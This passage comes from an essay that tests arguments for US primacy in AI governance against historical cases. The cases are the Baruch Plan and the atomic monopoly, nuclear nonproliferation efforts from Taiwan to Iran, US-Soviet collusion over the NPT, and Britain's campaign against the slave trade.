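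Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed a ban on atomic weapons. States would destroy their bombs within three months of the treaty taking effect, each country would punish violators under its own laws, and the Security Council veto would stay. Only the United States had atomic bombs, and it would have had to destroy them before it could be confident that no other country was making them. Historians doubt that the Soviet government expected anyone to accept the proposal.

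Gromyko rejected the American plan on 24 July. *Andrei Gromyko Flatly Rejects Baruch Plan at United Nations* (2021), an article on the Russian site nuremberg.media, reports a main Soviet objection, that the new system would decide by majority vote and the United States had the majority. In December the UN commission backed the American plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which was understood as a veto. *You need to know about the Baruch Plan* recounts that the talks dragged on until the Soviet test of August 1949 and that the United Nations dissolved the commission in 1952.

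A more generous American offer would probably have failed too. In August 1945 Stalin had committed himself to building a bomb, and he opposed letting in foreign inspectors. Forty years later, Gromyko was certain that Stalin would never have given up the project. Soviet documents in the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that Stalin followed the negotiations carefully but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable.

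Baruch and his advisers preferred no deal to one with larger concessions, because they expected the United States to dominate atomic weapons for decades. Zaidi and Dafoe find the same confidence among many other officials, who weren't very worried about an arms race that they expected to win. Their belief in a long lead made international control seem less urgent, whereas the third step of the primacy argument assumes that a long lead makes a state more willing to give up some of it for safety.

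### How long the monopoly would last

General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, which built the bomb, did more than any other official to spread that belief. From November 1945 he usually predicted that the Soviet Union would need 20 years to build its own. An American war plan called Pincher assumed that the monopoly would probably last until 1956. Baruch told the United Nations that another country might need "several years". The Soviet Union tested its first bomb just over four years after the first American test, so Bush and Conant's prediction was the closest.

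Groves had two main reasons for his forecast, and both were wrong. He thought Soviet industry was too primitive, and compared it to an oxcart beside an American automobile. He also thought the United States and its allies could buy nearly all the world's usable uranium, and in December 1945 he claimed they controlled 97% of the world's output. This early attempt to constrain a rival by denying it an input failed because the Soviet Union was better at finding high-grade uranium than Groves expected. He kept the buying programme secret, so few people could question a forecast that depended on it.

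A simple calculation might have made officials more cautious. Zaidi and Dafoe credit the researcher Carl Shulman with pointing out that Soviet economic output in 1946 was roughly 14 times the cost of the Manhattan Project. A project of that size would have taken less than 2% of Soviet output a year if spread over four years. The Soviet programme may have cost more than the American one, but a determined dictator could still have afforded it.

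The Soviet Union also had help. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who worked on the Manhattan Project, passed secrets to Soviet intelligence, and Stalin told his scientists to copy the American method. In August 1945 the US government published a semi-technical history of the project, partly because Groves wanted to justify the expense. The Soviet secret police had 30,000 copies printed in Russian.

### A small and secret stockpile

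The monopoly was also much weaker than the word suggests. The official figures below come from the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile*. Gartner's table of historical statistics, *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*, gives higher numbers.

| Year | Official count | Gartner's series |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 |
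| 1947 | 13 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 |
| 1950 | 299 | 369 |

Both series show a problem for anyone who hoped to use the bomb as leverage. The United States had few bombs when the Soviet Union was furthest from having one, and by the time it had a hundred or more, the monopoly was about to end. The bombs were also less powerful than later ones. According to the official figures, the whole 1948 stockpile had about as much explosive power as one average American nuclear weapon in 1955.

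Hardly anyone in the government knew how small the stockpile was. A military plan of January 1946 assumed 196 bombs when there were about seven, and Truman was visibly shocked in 1947 to learn how few there were. The Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010) quotes a 1949 speech by Senator Brien McMahon, the main author of the country's atomic energy law. McMahon asked whether the United States had five bombs, fifty or five hundred, and complained that only a few officials could answer. American negotiators therefore couldn't tell how strong their position was, and an honest exchange of information would have revealed that it was weak.

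### Why the bomb did not bring control

Even with a larger stockpile, the United States would have had to contend with the Soviet army, which still had 175 divisions after demobilising. The Western powers had about 375,000 occupation troops in Germany and Austria, and another 400,000 in the rest of Western Europe outside Britain. American planners expected that Soviet forces would occupy Europe and parts of Asia for at least a year if war broke out. Although Stalin could not reach American cities, he could threaten countries that the United States wanted to protect.

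The bomb partly made up for American weakness in conventional forces, so officials found it harder to give up. They thought they needed it to defend Europe for as long as war was possible. They could not easily rebuild the army instead, because voters were tired of war and wanted the soldiers home.

For Stalin, accepting the American plan would have meant a permanently inferior position. A Soviet physicist who advised the delegation expected any international authority to be American in practice. Inspectors would learn where the Soviet plants were, which would help American bombers find them, and the openness might weaken the regime at home. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that any inspection scheme could have given the Americans enough information without seeming to the Soviet government to threaten its existence. They think Stalin was confident that he could catch up, or compensate with larger conventional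 forces in the meantime.

Espionage shortened the monopoly and also hurt the talks. When Americans learned of a Soviet spy ring in February 1946, support for sharing atomic control dropped sharply. Disputes over Eastern Europe, Iran and Turkey damaged the talks further. By the middle of the year the US administration was negotiating mainly for propaganda, and the Soviet government was doing much the same.

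### The case for striking first

In 1947 James Forrestal, the secretary of defense, called the time before any rival could attack with weapons of mass destruction "our years of opportunity". He was not calling for war, but others drew that conclusion.

Generals Henry Arnold, Carl Spaatz and Curtis LeMay favoured using force to keep the Soviet Union from getting the bomb. In *Struggle for the World* (1947), the political scientist James Burnham proposed undermining the Soviet state through subversion and, if that failed, bombing its military targets. The newspaper columnists Joseph and Stewart Alsop also called for preventive war. The military analyst George Eliot's *If Russia Strikes* (1949) came closest to the strong version of primacy. Eliot wanted the United States to tell Stalin that it would bomb his atomic plants unless he accepted the Baruch Plan.

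The philosopher Bertrand Russell, well known as a pacifist, made the argument on grounds of safety. He wanted the United States to threaten war as part of a plan for world peace. According to someone who heard one of his speeches, he went further and said America should attack before the Soviet Union had the bomb, because two nuclear powers would sooner or later fight a war far worse than either world war. The two countries came close enough to that war in the Cuban missile crisis that his fear seems reasonable, but he was too certain. The attack he reportedly advised would have killed millions of people to prevent a war that the two countries avoided without it.

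Zaidi and Dafoe give several reasons why it never attacked:

- The public would not have supported another major war, and some officials thought that starting one would violate American principles.
- Many officials believed they could contain Soviet expansion through alliances and economic aid to Europe.
- The military had few bombs, trouble assembling and delivering them, and little idea where the Soviet atomic plants were.
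- Even a limited strike would probably have led to a general war, with millions of Soviet deaths and hundreds of thousands or more among America's allies.
- Most officials thought they had plenty of time. Many even opposed a programme to detect Soviet nuclear tests.

The last reason means that a mistake helped keep the peace. Zaidi and Dafoe think a strike could have become a realistic option if officials had been more alarmed about the Soviet programme and had known where to aim. Talk of preventive war did become more open in early 1950, after the Soviet test. Good intelligence about a rival's progress can help enforce an agreement, but without an agreement, the leading state can also use it to decide when and where to attack.

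The historian Niall Ferguson compares the current American lead in AI to these four years. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, calls American self-restraint in the late 1940s striking, but warns that unless China's leader has great faith in such restraint now, China may act first, most likely by taking control of Taiwan's chip industry. He wants the two countries to negotiate limits on AI instead. American restraint in the 1940s had some moral reasons, but it also came from a shortage of bombs, poor maps and a bad forecast. A Chinese planner could not count on any of those last three today, which supports Ferguson's warning.

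### Could the monopoly have achieved more?

Some people credit the monopoly with keeping Stalin cautious. Soviet troops left Iran in May 1946, two months after their deadline to withdraw. When the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin in 1948, it let American and British planes supply the city, and it ended the blockade the following May. It never invaded Western Europe, although it had the larger army. The US military believed at the time that the Soviet Union wanted to avoid a fight.

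The bomb may well have contributed to Soviet restraint, but how much is unclear. The Soviet Union had just lost more than 20 million people and had good reason to avoid any war with the United States, atomic or not. The monopoly also didn't stop it from starting the Berlin blockade. At most, these crises show deterrence, since Stalin refrained from starting attacks. Ending a weapons programme that was already under way would have required compellence, which the American monopoly never achieved. An order to close Chinese AI laboratories would also be an attempt at compellence.

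The United States never gave Stalin an ultimatum like Eliot's, and he might have backed down if he had believed one. But in 1946 the country had only about nine bombs to back such a threat, and by the official count it was 1950 before it had the 196 that its planners had assumed. It would also have had to find the Soviet plants, accept the likely loss of Western Europe, and then keep inspectors inside a hostile country for decades. Bombing could have delayed the Soviet programme, but it could not by itself have produced the cooperation the Baruch Plan depended on.

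Zaidi and Dafoe also suggest that agreement might have been possible if Stalin had died in 1945, because his successors might have been more accommodating. They think two equally strong powers might have found a fair bargain more easily, since each could have given up the same things. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, a review of 43 works, reports a similar argument by Boudreaux and colleagues. They contrast the Baruch Plan, which the Soviet Union saw as a way to lock in American dominance, with the later Non-Proliferation Treaty, which they think became possible only once each superpower was vulnerable to the other. Anthropic expects safety talks with China to go best when the United States is far ahead. The Baruch Plan is the clearest historical test of that idea, and it failed while the United States had an atomic monopoly.

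### The hydrogen bomb, a shorter lead

After the Soviet test, the United States tried to regain its lead with the far more powerful hydrogen bomb. It tested one in November 1952, and the Soviet Union tested a comparable design in November 1955. This lead was about a year shorter than the first. Some historians consider it shorter still, because the Soviet Union tested a smaller bomb that also used fusion in August 1953.

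During those three years, the American stockpile grew from 841 weapons to 2,422, and its total explosive power rose from 50 megatons to 2,880. This was a much larger military advantage than the monopoly of 1946, but it gave the United States no more control over Soviet research. The United States also responded to the Soviet bomb by building a more dangerous weapon, which shows what a leading state may do when its lead shrinks.

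According to Norris (2013), in *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013*, Americans repeatedly believed that better weapons would make them secure, but each time the Soviet Union eventually matched the advance, from smaller warheads to more accurate missiles, and the United States looked for the next one. Chester Barnard, a consultant on the Acheson–Lilienthal report, had called the belief in security through better weapons "a most deadly illusion" in 1950. Norris's judgement that the United States could never make use of its superiority is probably too sweeping, since an advantage can deter an attack without anyone noticing. His claim that the United States could not keep its leads is better supported.

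### What is different about AI

In 1946 the American government owned the bombs, the factories and the secrets, so it could offer to give them up. Private companies now build the most advanced AI, so a government that wanted to accept limits in return for other countries doing the same would first have to restrict its own companies. There would also be less shared fear to motivate an agreement, because everyone knew after Hiroshima what an atomic bomb did, while the case that people could lose control of AI still rests largely on argument and experiment.

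An AI model is probably easier to copy than the bomb was. The Soviet Union needed spies and enormous factories to reproduce the bomb, whereas someone who steals a finished AI model has a file that runs on ordinary AI chips. In work that Hatz reviews, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that even with security as tight as at Los Alamos, the wartime bomb laboratory, key ideas would leak and rivals would stay close behind. That would leave little time for safety research. In 2026 Anthropic released Mythos, a model unusually good at finding security flaws, and expected others to match it within six to 18 months, according to Ferguson. But advanced chips are harder to make than AI models are to copy, so a leader may have more success denying a rival chips than Groves had with uranium.

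Strict limits on AI would disrupt the economy far more than atomic control would have in 1946. Hardly anybody depended on nuclear power then, so the Authority could have taken over the dangerous plants with little economic disruption, but AI data centres already serve businesses and the public. An AI breakthrough also doesn't produce anything like the fallout that reveals a nuclear test. However, a leader in AI can offer a rival useful services in exchange for accepting limits, while Truman had little of that kind to offer.

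The most important difference may be that a lead in AI could grow by itself. An atomic bomb doesn't help anyone design a better bomb, and extra bombs add little once both sides can retaliate after an attack. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which further gains in AI capability would similarly stop being useful. If AI systems take over AI research, a lead of months could widen as it does in Bostrom's curves, and the leader might gain more power over its rivals than the United States had in the 1940s. Stalin could wait because he expected to catch up and his army protected him in the meantime, but a rival facing a lead that grew every month could not count on catching up.

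## How the United States limited the spread of nuclear weapons

The United States couldn't stop the Soviet Union from building a bomb, but it had much more success with other countries. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. More than 30 countries have explored getting them since 1945, but only nine have them today. American pressure is a large part of the reason, which makes nuclear nonproliferation the best historical evidence that a leading state can impose constraints on others.

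The historian Francis Gavin (2015), in *Strategies of Inhibition*, argued that slowing, halting and reversing the spread of nuclear weapons has been an aim of American foreign policy, separate from containing communism or opening up trade. The United States pressed friends as well as enemies, mainly to protect itself from nuclear attack and keep its freedom to act abroad. If Gavin is right, seeing other countries' weapons as a threat to itself is enough reason for a leading state to enforce limits on a dangerous technology.

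### From promises to bombs

A country that wants a nuclear weapon needs either highly enriched uranium, which it can make in an enrichment plant, or plutonium, which it can extract from used reactor fuel in a reprocessing plant. Both kinds of plant also have civilian uses, so much of American policy has been about who may own one.

The mildest tool is a promise of protection. An ally that trusts the United States to defend it, if necessary with nuclear weapons, has less need for its own. The United States can also warn the ally that a bomb programme would put the alliance at risk. For the warning to work, the ally has to believe that American protection will end if it builds a bomb and continue if it doesn't.

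The United States also used its position as a supplier of reactors, fuel and loans for nuclear power, to which it could attach conditions. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974 with plutonium from a Canadian-supplied reactor, the main exporters, including the Soviet Union, began to agree on common rules. Gheorghe (2019), in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market*, describes the spread of nuclear weapons as a market with suppliers, buyers and "thwarters" who try to block sales. In this account, unless the existing suppliers form a cartel, new ones enter the market and compete for customers.

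The threat of sanctions may deter a government that depends heavily on American trade or aid from ever starting a nuclear weapons programme. A government that starts one anyway has probably decided that it can withstand sanctions. The sanctions reported in the news therefore tend to be those imposed after the threat failed.

Inspections rest mostly on the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia (then the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and let inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check their nuclear material. The inspectors can warn other countries if they find signs that a government is breaking that promise, and they let a government that is keeping it prove that, but they can't force anyone to comply.

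Sabotage and bombing are the most forceful tools. The Stuxnet worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed an estimated 1,000 of the centrifuges Iran used to enrich uranium, but Iran replaced them. Fuhrmann notes in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* that attacks on nuclear sites are relatively rare.

These tools sometimes work against each other. *The End of Inhibition?* (Anderson, Bell and Tretter, 2023) points out that an alliance can reassure a friend but frighten an enemy into wanting a bomb. Help with nuclear power gives the United States leverage over a country's programme, but it also teaches that country's engineers skills they could use to make weapons.

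### Taiwan: fifteen years of promises

Taiwan began its nuclear weapons project in the 1960s, when China was building its own bomb. President Nixon's visit to Beijing in 1972 gave Taiwan's leaders another reason to doubt that the United States would always defend them. That November, American intelligence concluded that Taiwan intended to develop the ability to make and test a nuclear device. A research reactor bought from Canada could produce enough plutonium for two weapons a year.

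Taiwan still needed a reprocessing plant. In January 1973 American diplomats urged its foreign minister not to buy one, while the United States put pressure on Germany and other possible suppliers, according to the Taipei Times (1999). By November the minister was assuring visiting American experts that Taiwan had "definitely dropped" the idea. Declassified documents in Burr (2007), *U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s*, show what happened next:

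- **September 1976.** The United States has what it considers conclusive evidence that Taiwan's nuclear research institute is secretly trying to acquire reprocessing technology. Taiwan promises to stop all such work.
- **Early 1977.** Inspectors find suspicious activities at the institute. The United States demands that its research turn towards producing power, and Premier Chiang Ching-kuo agrees.
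- **Summer 1978.** A visiting American team sees signs of a secret enrichment programme. Chiang declares that his government has no intention of developing nuclear weapons.
- **January 1988.** The institute's deputy director, Colonel Chang Hsien-yi, disappears with his family. He had been informing the CIA. American officials then find a hot cell, a shielded room for handling highly radioactive material, and make Taiwan dismantle it and shut down the research reactor.

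The Diplomat's *Taiwan's 20th Century Brush With a Nuclear Capability* (2019) explains why the problem kept coming back. Taiwan's government wanted everything it would need to build a bomb within a few months, before Beijing or Washington could intervene, but it wasn't set on building one. A government can hide a programme like that inside ordinary research for years.

The United States stopped Taiwan from building nuclear weapons, but it needed extraordinary access to do so. American teams repeatedly visited Taiwan's laboratories, and the CIA had an informant near the top of the programme. Chiang complained that the United States was treating Taiwan "in a fashion which few other countries would tolerate". Taiwan accepted this treatment because it depended on American protection. Burr observes that the United States had no such power over India or Pakistan.

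### South Korea: the same promise as carrot and stick

In early 1970 the Nixon administration decided to withdraw 20,000 of its 63,000 troops from South Korea. President Park Chung-hee feared that the United States might eventually abandon his country and started a secret nuclear weapons programme, as Burr (2017) recounts in *The United States and South Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program, 1974-1976, Part I*. Park said publicly in June 1975 that South Korea would have to develop its own nuclear weapons if it lost American nuclear protection.

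The programme depended on a reprocessing plant from France. In September 1975 South Korea's acting foreign minister refused to cancel it, insisting it was only for study and research. A month later the American deputy secretary of state told the South Korean ambassador that the plant could produce 20 kilograms of plutonium a year, enough for about three bombs of the type dropped on Nagasaki. The ambassador conceded that this was a devastating point.

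American officials also had money to bargain with. In *Approach to South Korea on Reprocessing*, a memorandum written for Secretary of State Henry Kissinger, White House advisers Lodal and Elliott proposed warning South Korea that the plant could endanger an American loan for its second American-built power reactor. Another American memorandum warned that the plant could weaken domestic support for the alliance.

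The suppliers mattered almost as much as the threats. Canada, which was selling South Korea a reactor, pressed it to ratify the NPT, and Park's government did so in April 1975. France's representative at the IAEA said that reprocessing sales weren't very profitable and that France wouldn't object to cancelling the deal if its company was compensated. Park ended the talks with France in January 1976 and suspended the weapons programme that December, according to the CIA account in the Nautilus Institute's *Park Chung Hee, the CIA, and the Bomb*. In 1982, Chun Doo-hwan, who came to power after Park's assassination in 1979, closed the institutes involved.

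American policy both caused South Korea's nuclear weapons programme and helped end it. President Park Chung-hee wanted a bomb because he doubted American protection, and gave up the programme because he couldn't risk losing the protection that remained. The United States had this leverage only because it was already defending South Korea, so it doesn't have the same leverage over China, which it doesn't defend.

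Both governments could also give way without admitting that they had cheated. In *Deniability in the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, Pauly (2021) argues that governments caught seeking a bomb comply more readily if they can claim the work was always peaceful, because backing down then damages their standing less with their audiences. Deniability might also help with AI, since a government could quietly shrink a large training project and say it had always been commercial. But the overlap between civilian and military AI would also make it easier to continue the project in secret.

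### North Korea, which had little to lose

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985, but in 1992 inspectors found discrepancies in its account of its plutonium. The Clinton administration considered bombing the Yongbyon nuclear complex in 1994, but thought North Korea might respond by starting a war that would kill huge numbers of people in Seoul, which lies within range of North Korean artillery.

The two sides made a deal instead in October 1994. North Korea froze its reactor and reprocessing plant, and the United States agreed to arrange deliveries of fuel oil and two power reactors of a type less suited to making bombs. Inspectors monitored the freeze for eight years. In 2002 the United States accused North Korea of running a secret enrichment programme, and the oil deliveries stopped. North Korea expelled the inspectors, left the NPT in January 2003 and tested a bomb in October 2006.

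The United States had far less leverage over North Korea than over Taiwan or South Korea. Its troops were in the region to fight North Korea, so it couldn't apply pressure by threatening to withdraw them. North Korea traded little with the West, and China, its main trading partner, didn't want the regime to collapse. Anderson and colleagues describe this as "sheltered pursuit", the political scientist Vipin Narang's term for seeking a bomb under the protection of a powerful patron, which makes a state much harder to coerce.

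The freeze still kept Yongbyon from producing plutonium for eight years, longer than any bombing raid could have been sure of doing. But North Korea now has missiles that can reach the United States, which has made American promises to South Korea less believable. In April 2023 the United States agreed to consult South Korea more closely on nuclear matters and to send its forces to the region more visibly, and South Korea repeated its pledge not to build a bomb. Anderson and colleagues see this as the United States having to "pay more" for the same restraint. According to Geopolitical Monitor's *The Secret History of South Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program*, 60 to 70% of South Koreans want their country to have its own nuclear weapons.

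### What the raid on Osirak did

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed the Osirak research reactor in Iraq. The United States had no part in the attack and joined the rest of the UN Security Council in condemning it. But supporters of preventive strikes often cite the attack as a success, because Iraq still had no bomb when it fought the American-led coalition ten years later.

*Revisiting Osirak* (Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, 2011) uses new Iraqi sources to show that the Osirak raid had mixed effects. The raid set off a secret weapons programme where none had existed, but it also forced Iraq to take a harder and slower technical route. The programme was very inefficient, yet a decade later Iraq was on the threshold of being able to make nuclear weapons. Braut-Hegghammer considers the more intense Iraqi effort the most important result.

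The reactor may not have been much of a threat. Reiter argues in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* that it was poorly suited to producing plutonium. A policy brief from Harvard's Belfer Center describes it as a place for Iraqis to gain experience they might later use in a larger reactor hidden from inspectors. Three months after the raid, Saddam Hussein started a fast and well-funded secret programme, according to RealClearWorld's *The New Conventional Wisdom on Osirak?* (2012).

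Defenders of the raid can reply that Saddam might have started a weapons programme even without it, since he was at war with Iran and had the money, and that he would then have had a reactor and trained staff. They may be right, but the raid destroyed a reactor that inspectors could visit, and inspectors didn't find the programme that followed until after the 1991 Gulf War.

Force did eventually end that programme. After Iraq's defeat in 1991, the Security Council made disarmament a condition of the ceasefire, and inspectors spent years finding and destroying the equipment. Outsiders did impose technical limits inside a hostile country, but this took a lost war, a government too weak to keep the inspectors out, and a resolution that the Soviet Union and China both voted for. Even then, the United States wasn't convinced by what the inspectors had achieved, and in 2003 it invaded Iraq, partly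 over a nuclear programme that no longer existed.

### Iran: a deal, a withdrawal and two wars

The 2015 agreement with Iran was probably the strongest American success against an adversary. In return for relief from sanctions, Iran agreed to cut its centrifuges by about two-thirds, keep its uranium enrichment far below the level needed for a bomb, hold only a small stock of enriched uranium and accept much closer inspections. The United States negotiated alongside Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China, so Iran had no major buyer or supplier to turn to instead.

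The IAEA repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. President Trump nevertheless withdrew from the agreement in May 2018 and brought back sanctions, objecting that key limits would expire and that the agreement didn't cover missiles. Colin Kahl, an American official who had worked on the negotiations, replied that the United States couldn't expect a much better deal with less leverage than it had in 2015. Iran began to break the limits in 2019 and was enriching uranium to 60% by 2021, close to the roughly 90% considered weapons-grade. It also kept selling oil to China, and Anderson and colleagues note that those sales were higher by 2022 than in 2017, before the sanctions returned.

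On 13 June 2025 Israel began a 12-day bombing campaign against Iran, and the United States joined it. The attacks destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating, as Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA the next month. On 28 February 2026 Israel and the United States attacked again and started a wider war, in which they also targeted nuclear sites. A ceasefire followed on 8 April. On 18 June Iran and the United States signed a memorandum on ending the war, which set a deadline of 17 August for a final nuclear agreement. They missed the deadline.

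By early December 2026 there was no sign of a settlement. According to Xinhua's *Iran's atomic chief says nuclear talks not authorized by supreme leader* (2026), Mohammad Eslami, head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, said on 7 December that the supreme leader, Mojtaba Khamenei, had not permitted nuclear talks with the United States. Eslami also said that no IAEA inspectors were in the country and that Iran wasn't considering letting them into the bombed sites. He denied that Iran wanted nuclear weapons. In November, Iran's foreign ministry had ruled out suspending or reducing enrichment to get a deal, and its top security official had refused to send the country's enriched uranium abroad.

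The bombing badly damaged the buildings, but it also deprived the outside world of most of its knowledge of the programme. The IAEA's last estimate of Iran's highly enriched uranium, 440.9 kilograms, dates from the day the bombing began, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026). That would be enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. The agency can't establish where the uranium is now. In the quarter before its November meeting, its only inspections in Iran were at the undamaged Bushehr power plant.

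A fourth enrichment plant shows the problem even more clearly. Iran declared it to the IAEA on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing began that day and they have never seen the plant. Diplomats think it is in a tunnel network at Isfahan, but the IAEA doesn't know its exact location or whether it contains nuclear material (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026).

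Iran can probably make much less enriched uranium than it could before the strikes of June 2025, but other countries also know much less about what it has. It is too early to say whether the outcome will resemble what happened in Iraq after the bombing of Osirak. Supporters of the strikes can argue that a country without working plants is less dangerous than one with inspected plants, at least for some years. But the 2015 agreement had limited the programme and given inspectors access to it, and the United States withdrew from that agreement after leading the effort to reach it.

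Other governments can conclude from these cases that nuclear weapons protect a state from American attack. The United States has bombed Iran, which has no nuclear weapons, but not North Korea, which has them. A state that expects a stronger power to attack its AI programme might likewise hurry to develop it to the point where an attack would be too dangerous.

### How Moscow helped

Aschenbrenner cites the nuclear nonproliferation regime as a precedent for limits on AI backed by American power. But the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman (2015), in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, argue that limits on this scale were possible only because the United States and the Soviet Union worked together, often privately and at the expense of smaller states.

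Two older explanations of the NPT compete. One treats it as a grand bargain in which countries without nuclear weapons agreed to stay that way, in return for help with peaceful nuclear technology and a promise that the nuclear powers would work towards disarmament. They could also expect that their neighbours wouldn't build bombs. The other treats the treaty as a cartel, in which the strong forced an unequal arrangement on the weak.

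In Coe and Vaynman's formal model, most countries comply willingly because they prefer a world with few nuclear states, but a few want a bomb regardless and somebody has to stop them. An example with invented numbers shows why both willing compliance and coercion are necessary. In this example, each superpower values a world with few nuclear states at 60 and loses 10 by coercing one unwilling country.

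- If four countries hold out, coercing them costs 40, and either superpower would pay for it.
- If twenty hold out, it costs 200, which is more than the 120 that the two superpowers would gain together.
- If only four hold out but the other superpower protects them, the cost per country might rise to 30. The total is then 120, and neither superpower would pay that by itself.

Cooperation also keeps one superpower from exploiting the other's restraint. The United States would have been foolish to deny West Germany nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union had been giving them to its own allies.

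Coe and Vaynman find evidence that the United States and the Soviet Union colluded to limit the spread of nuclear weapons, both in the negotiations over the NPT and in their responses to countries that refused to join it or broke its rules. The two superpowers pressured reluctant states and generally avoided offering help or protection to those that wanted a bomb. Coe and Vaynman's theory implies that the nonproliferation regime greatly reduced the number of nuclear states, although earlier studies had found otherwise.

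In the 1950s, the United States and the Soviet Union each saw advantages in letting some of their allies have nuclear weapons. Coe and Vaynman think the superpowers changed their minds after seeing how independent France and China became once they were building their own. The historian Leopoldo Nuti, a reviewer in Maddux and Macdonald (2017), *Article Review Forum 68*, thinks the main cause was instead that the Soviet Union caught up in nuclear strength, which left both superpowers vulnerable and eager to stabilise Europe. For Moscow, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was above all a way to keep West Germany from getting a bomb. The Soviet Union didn't criticise India for testing one in 1974, after West Germany had signed.

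Nuti's explanation, if it is right, is a problem for advocates of primacy, because it means the most successful system of limits on a dangerous technology became possible only after the United States had lost its clear superiority. This matches the argument that the Baruch Plan failed partly because the two sides were so unequal. In Coe and Vaynman's explanation, the two sides don't need to be equally strong, but the rival must want the same limits.

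Without Soviet agreement, American efforts to stop a country from building nuclear weapons could fail, as they did with China. In 1963 the Kennedy administration sounded out the Soviet leadership about acting together against the Chinese programme. The Soviets showed no interest, the United States didn't attack alone, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964.

### Why China is a harder case

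The United States had the most success limiting the spread of nuclear weapons among allies that needed its protection and weak states that had nowhere else to turn. This is good evidence for the second and fourth steps of the primacy argument when the target is a country like Taiwan in 1976, but poor evidence about China, which needs no American protection and has its own nuclear weapons. Other states also turn to China to escape American pressure, as Iran did by selling it oil.

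The United States has also lost some of the advantages it had during the Cold War. It has supplied only four of the 33 foreign-built power reactors begun since 2000, while China and Russia have supplied 19. When it negotiated with Vietnam in 2014, it had to settle for a non-binding statement on enrichment because Japan and Russia would sell reactors with fewer conditions. Anderson and colleagues cite an index of national power in which the American share fell from 15% in 1989 to 13% in 2016, while China's rose from 11% to 23%. That index heavily weights population and steel, so it probably exaggerates China's position, but few measures would show China to be as dependent on the United States as South Korea was in the 1970s.

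American governments also made exceptions for countries whose help they needed. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979, the United States wanted Pakistan's help more than it wanted to stop Pakistan's bomb. Defense Secretary Harold Brown said that the United States still objected to the bomb programme but would "set that aside for the time being". Gavin would point out that American officials kept trying to limit the damage, for instance by discouraging Pakistan from testing. Still, a leading state with several aims won't always put safety first, even when the restrictions apply to another state.

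The United States was even less willing to restrict itself. The NPT let it keep its nuclear weapons, and it mostly had to persuade other countries to give something up. A leader in AI would also have to limit its own most advanced systems, since those are the ones people might lose control of first. The nuclear record provides little evidence about whether it would, so it barely tests the third step.

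The Cold War precedent fits a joint strategy better than it fits military primacy. The United States and China could agree to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and smaller states while each kept its own laboratories. Both would have an interest in such a deal, as the superpowers had in the NPT, and each could refuse to shelter countries that the other was trying to restrain. But the United States would have to treat China as a partner in enforcing the limits, and the race between the two countries would need a separate agreement. Even this limited deal would be difficult now. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation*, published in January 2026, warns that growing rivalry between the great powers is weakening the cooperation that the nuclear regime depends on.

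## Leading powers and three earlier limits on trade and weapons

Leading states have also tried different ways of limiting things other than nuclear weapons. Britain used its navy to stop other countries' slave trading. The United States gave up the chance to have the world's largest navy in return for limits on everyone's battleships. In 1969 it renounced biological weapons without first getting anything in return.

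### Britain and the Atlantic slave trade

Britain was the leading slave trader when it banned its own subjects from the trade in 1807. Its ships had carried 52% of the enslaved people taken across the Atlantic between 1791 and 1805, and its colonies produced 55% of the world's sugar. It also had by far the strongest navy. Britain spent the next sixty years trying to make other countries stop too. *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (Kaufmann and Pape, 1999) calls this the most expensive international moral effort in modern history.

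They estimate that about 5,000 British people died in the campaign, mainly from disease, and that it cost 1.8% of national income a year. The patrols, courts and diplomacy cost only 0.05%. Most of the rest came from limits Britain placed on itself. It lost the profits of slave trading, sold less to its Caribbean colonies and paid more for sugar. By 1850 its share of world sugar production had fallen to 15%. The 1.8% figure depends on a guess about what Britain would have earned without the campaign, so it is much less certain than the 0.05%.

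Britain's campaign against the slave trade is the best historical evidence for the third step of the primacy argument, because a dominant state gave up a profitable business and kept paying for the campaign for decades. Kaufmann and Pape explain it mainly through domestic politics. Most committed abolitionists were Protestants outside the Church of England, and many feared that God would punish the whole country for slavery. After 1832 these Protestants made up about 21% of voters, while the two main parties were usually 4 to 16 points apart, so either party risked defeat if it lost their support.

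The historian Robin Blackburn, who is more sceptical about Britain's motives, writes in *Gunboat Abolitionism* that part of the ruling class saw abolition as a fitting aim for an empire and wanted to deny the Americans moral credit for acting first. Prestige may well have helped, but it would hardly have been enough by itself. A government that slowed its own AI companies for years would probably also need voters who cared about the issue more than their parties did.

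The navy couldn't simply stop every slave ship. In 1817 a British judge ruled that it had no right to search foreign ships in peacetime without a treaty. Britain therefore negotiated with one country after another, and wanted three things from each:

- The right of each navy to search the other country's merchant ships.
- Joint courts, with judges from both countries, to try the ships they seized.
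- Permission to condemn a ship fitted out for slaving even if it had no captives on board.

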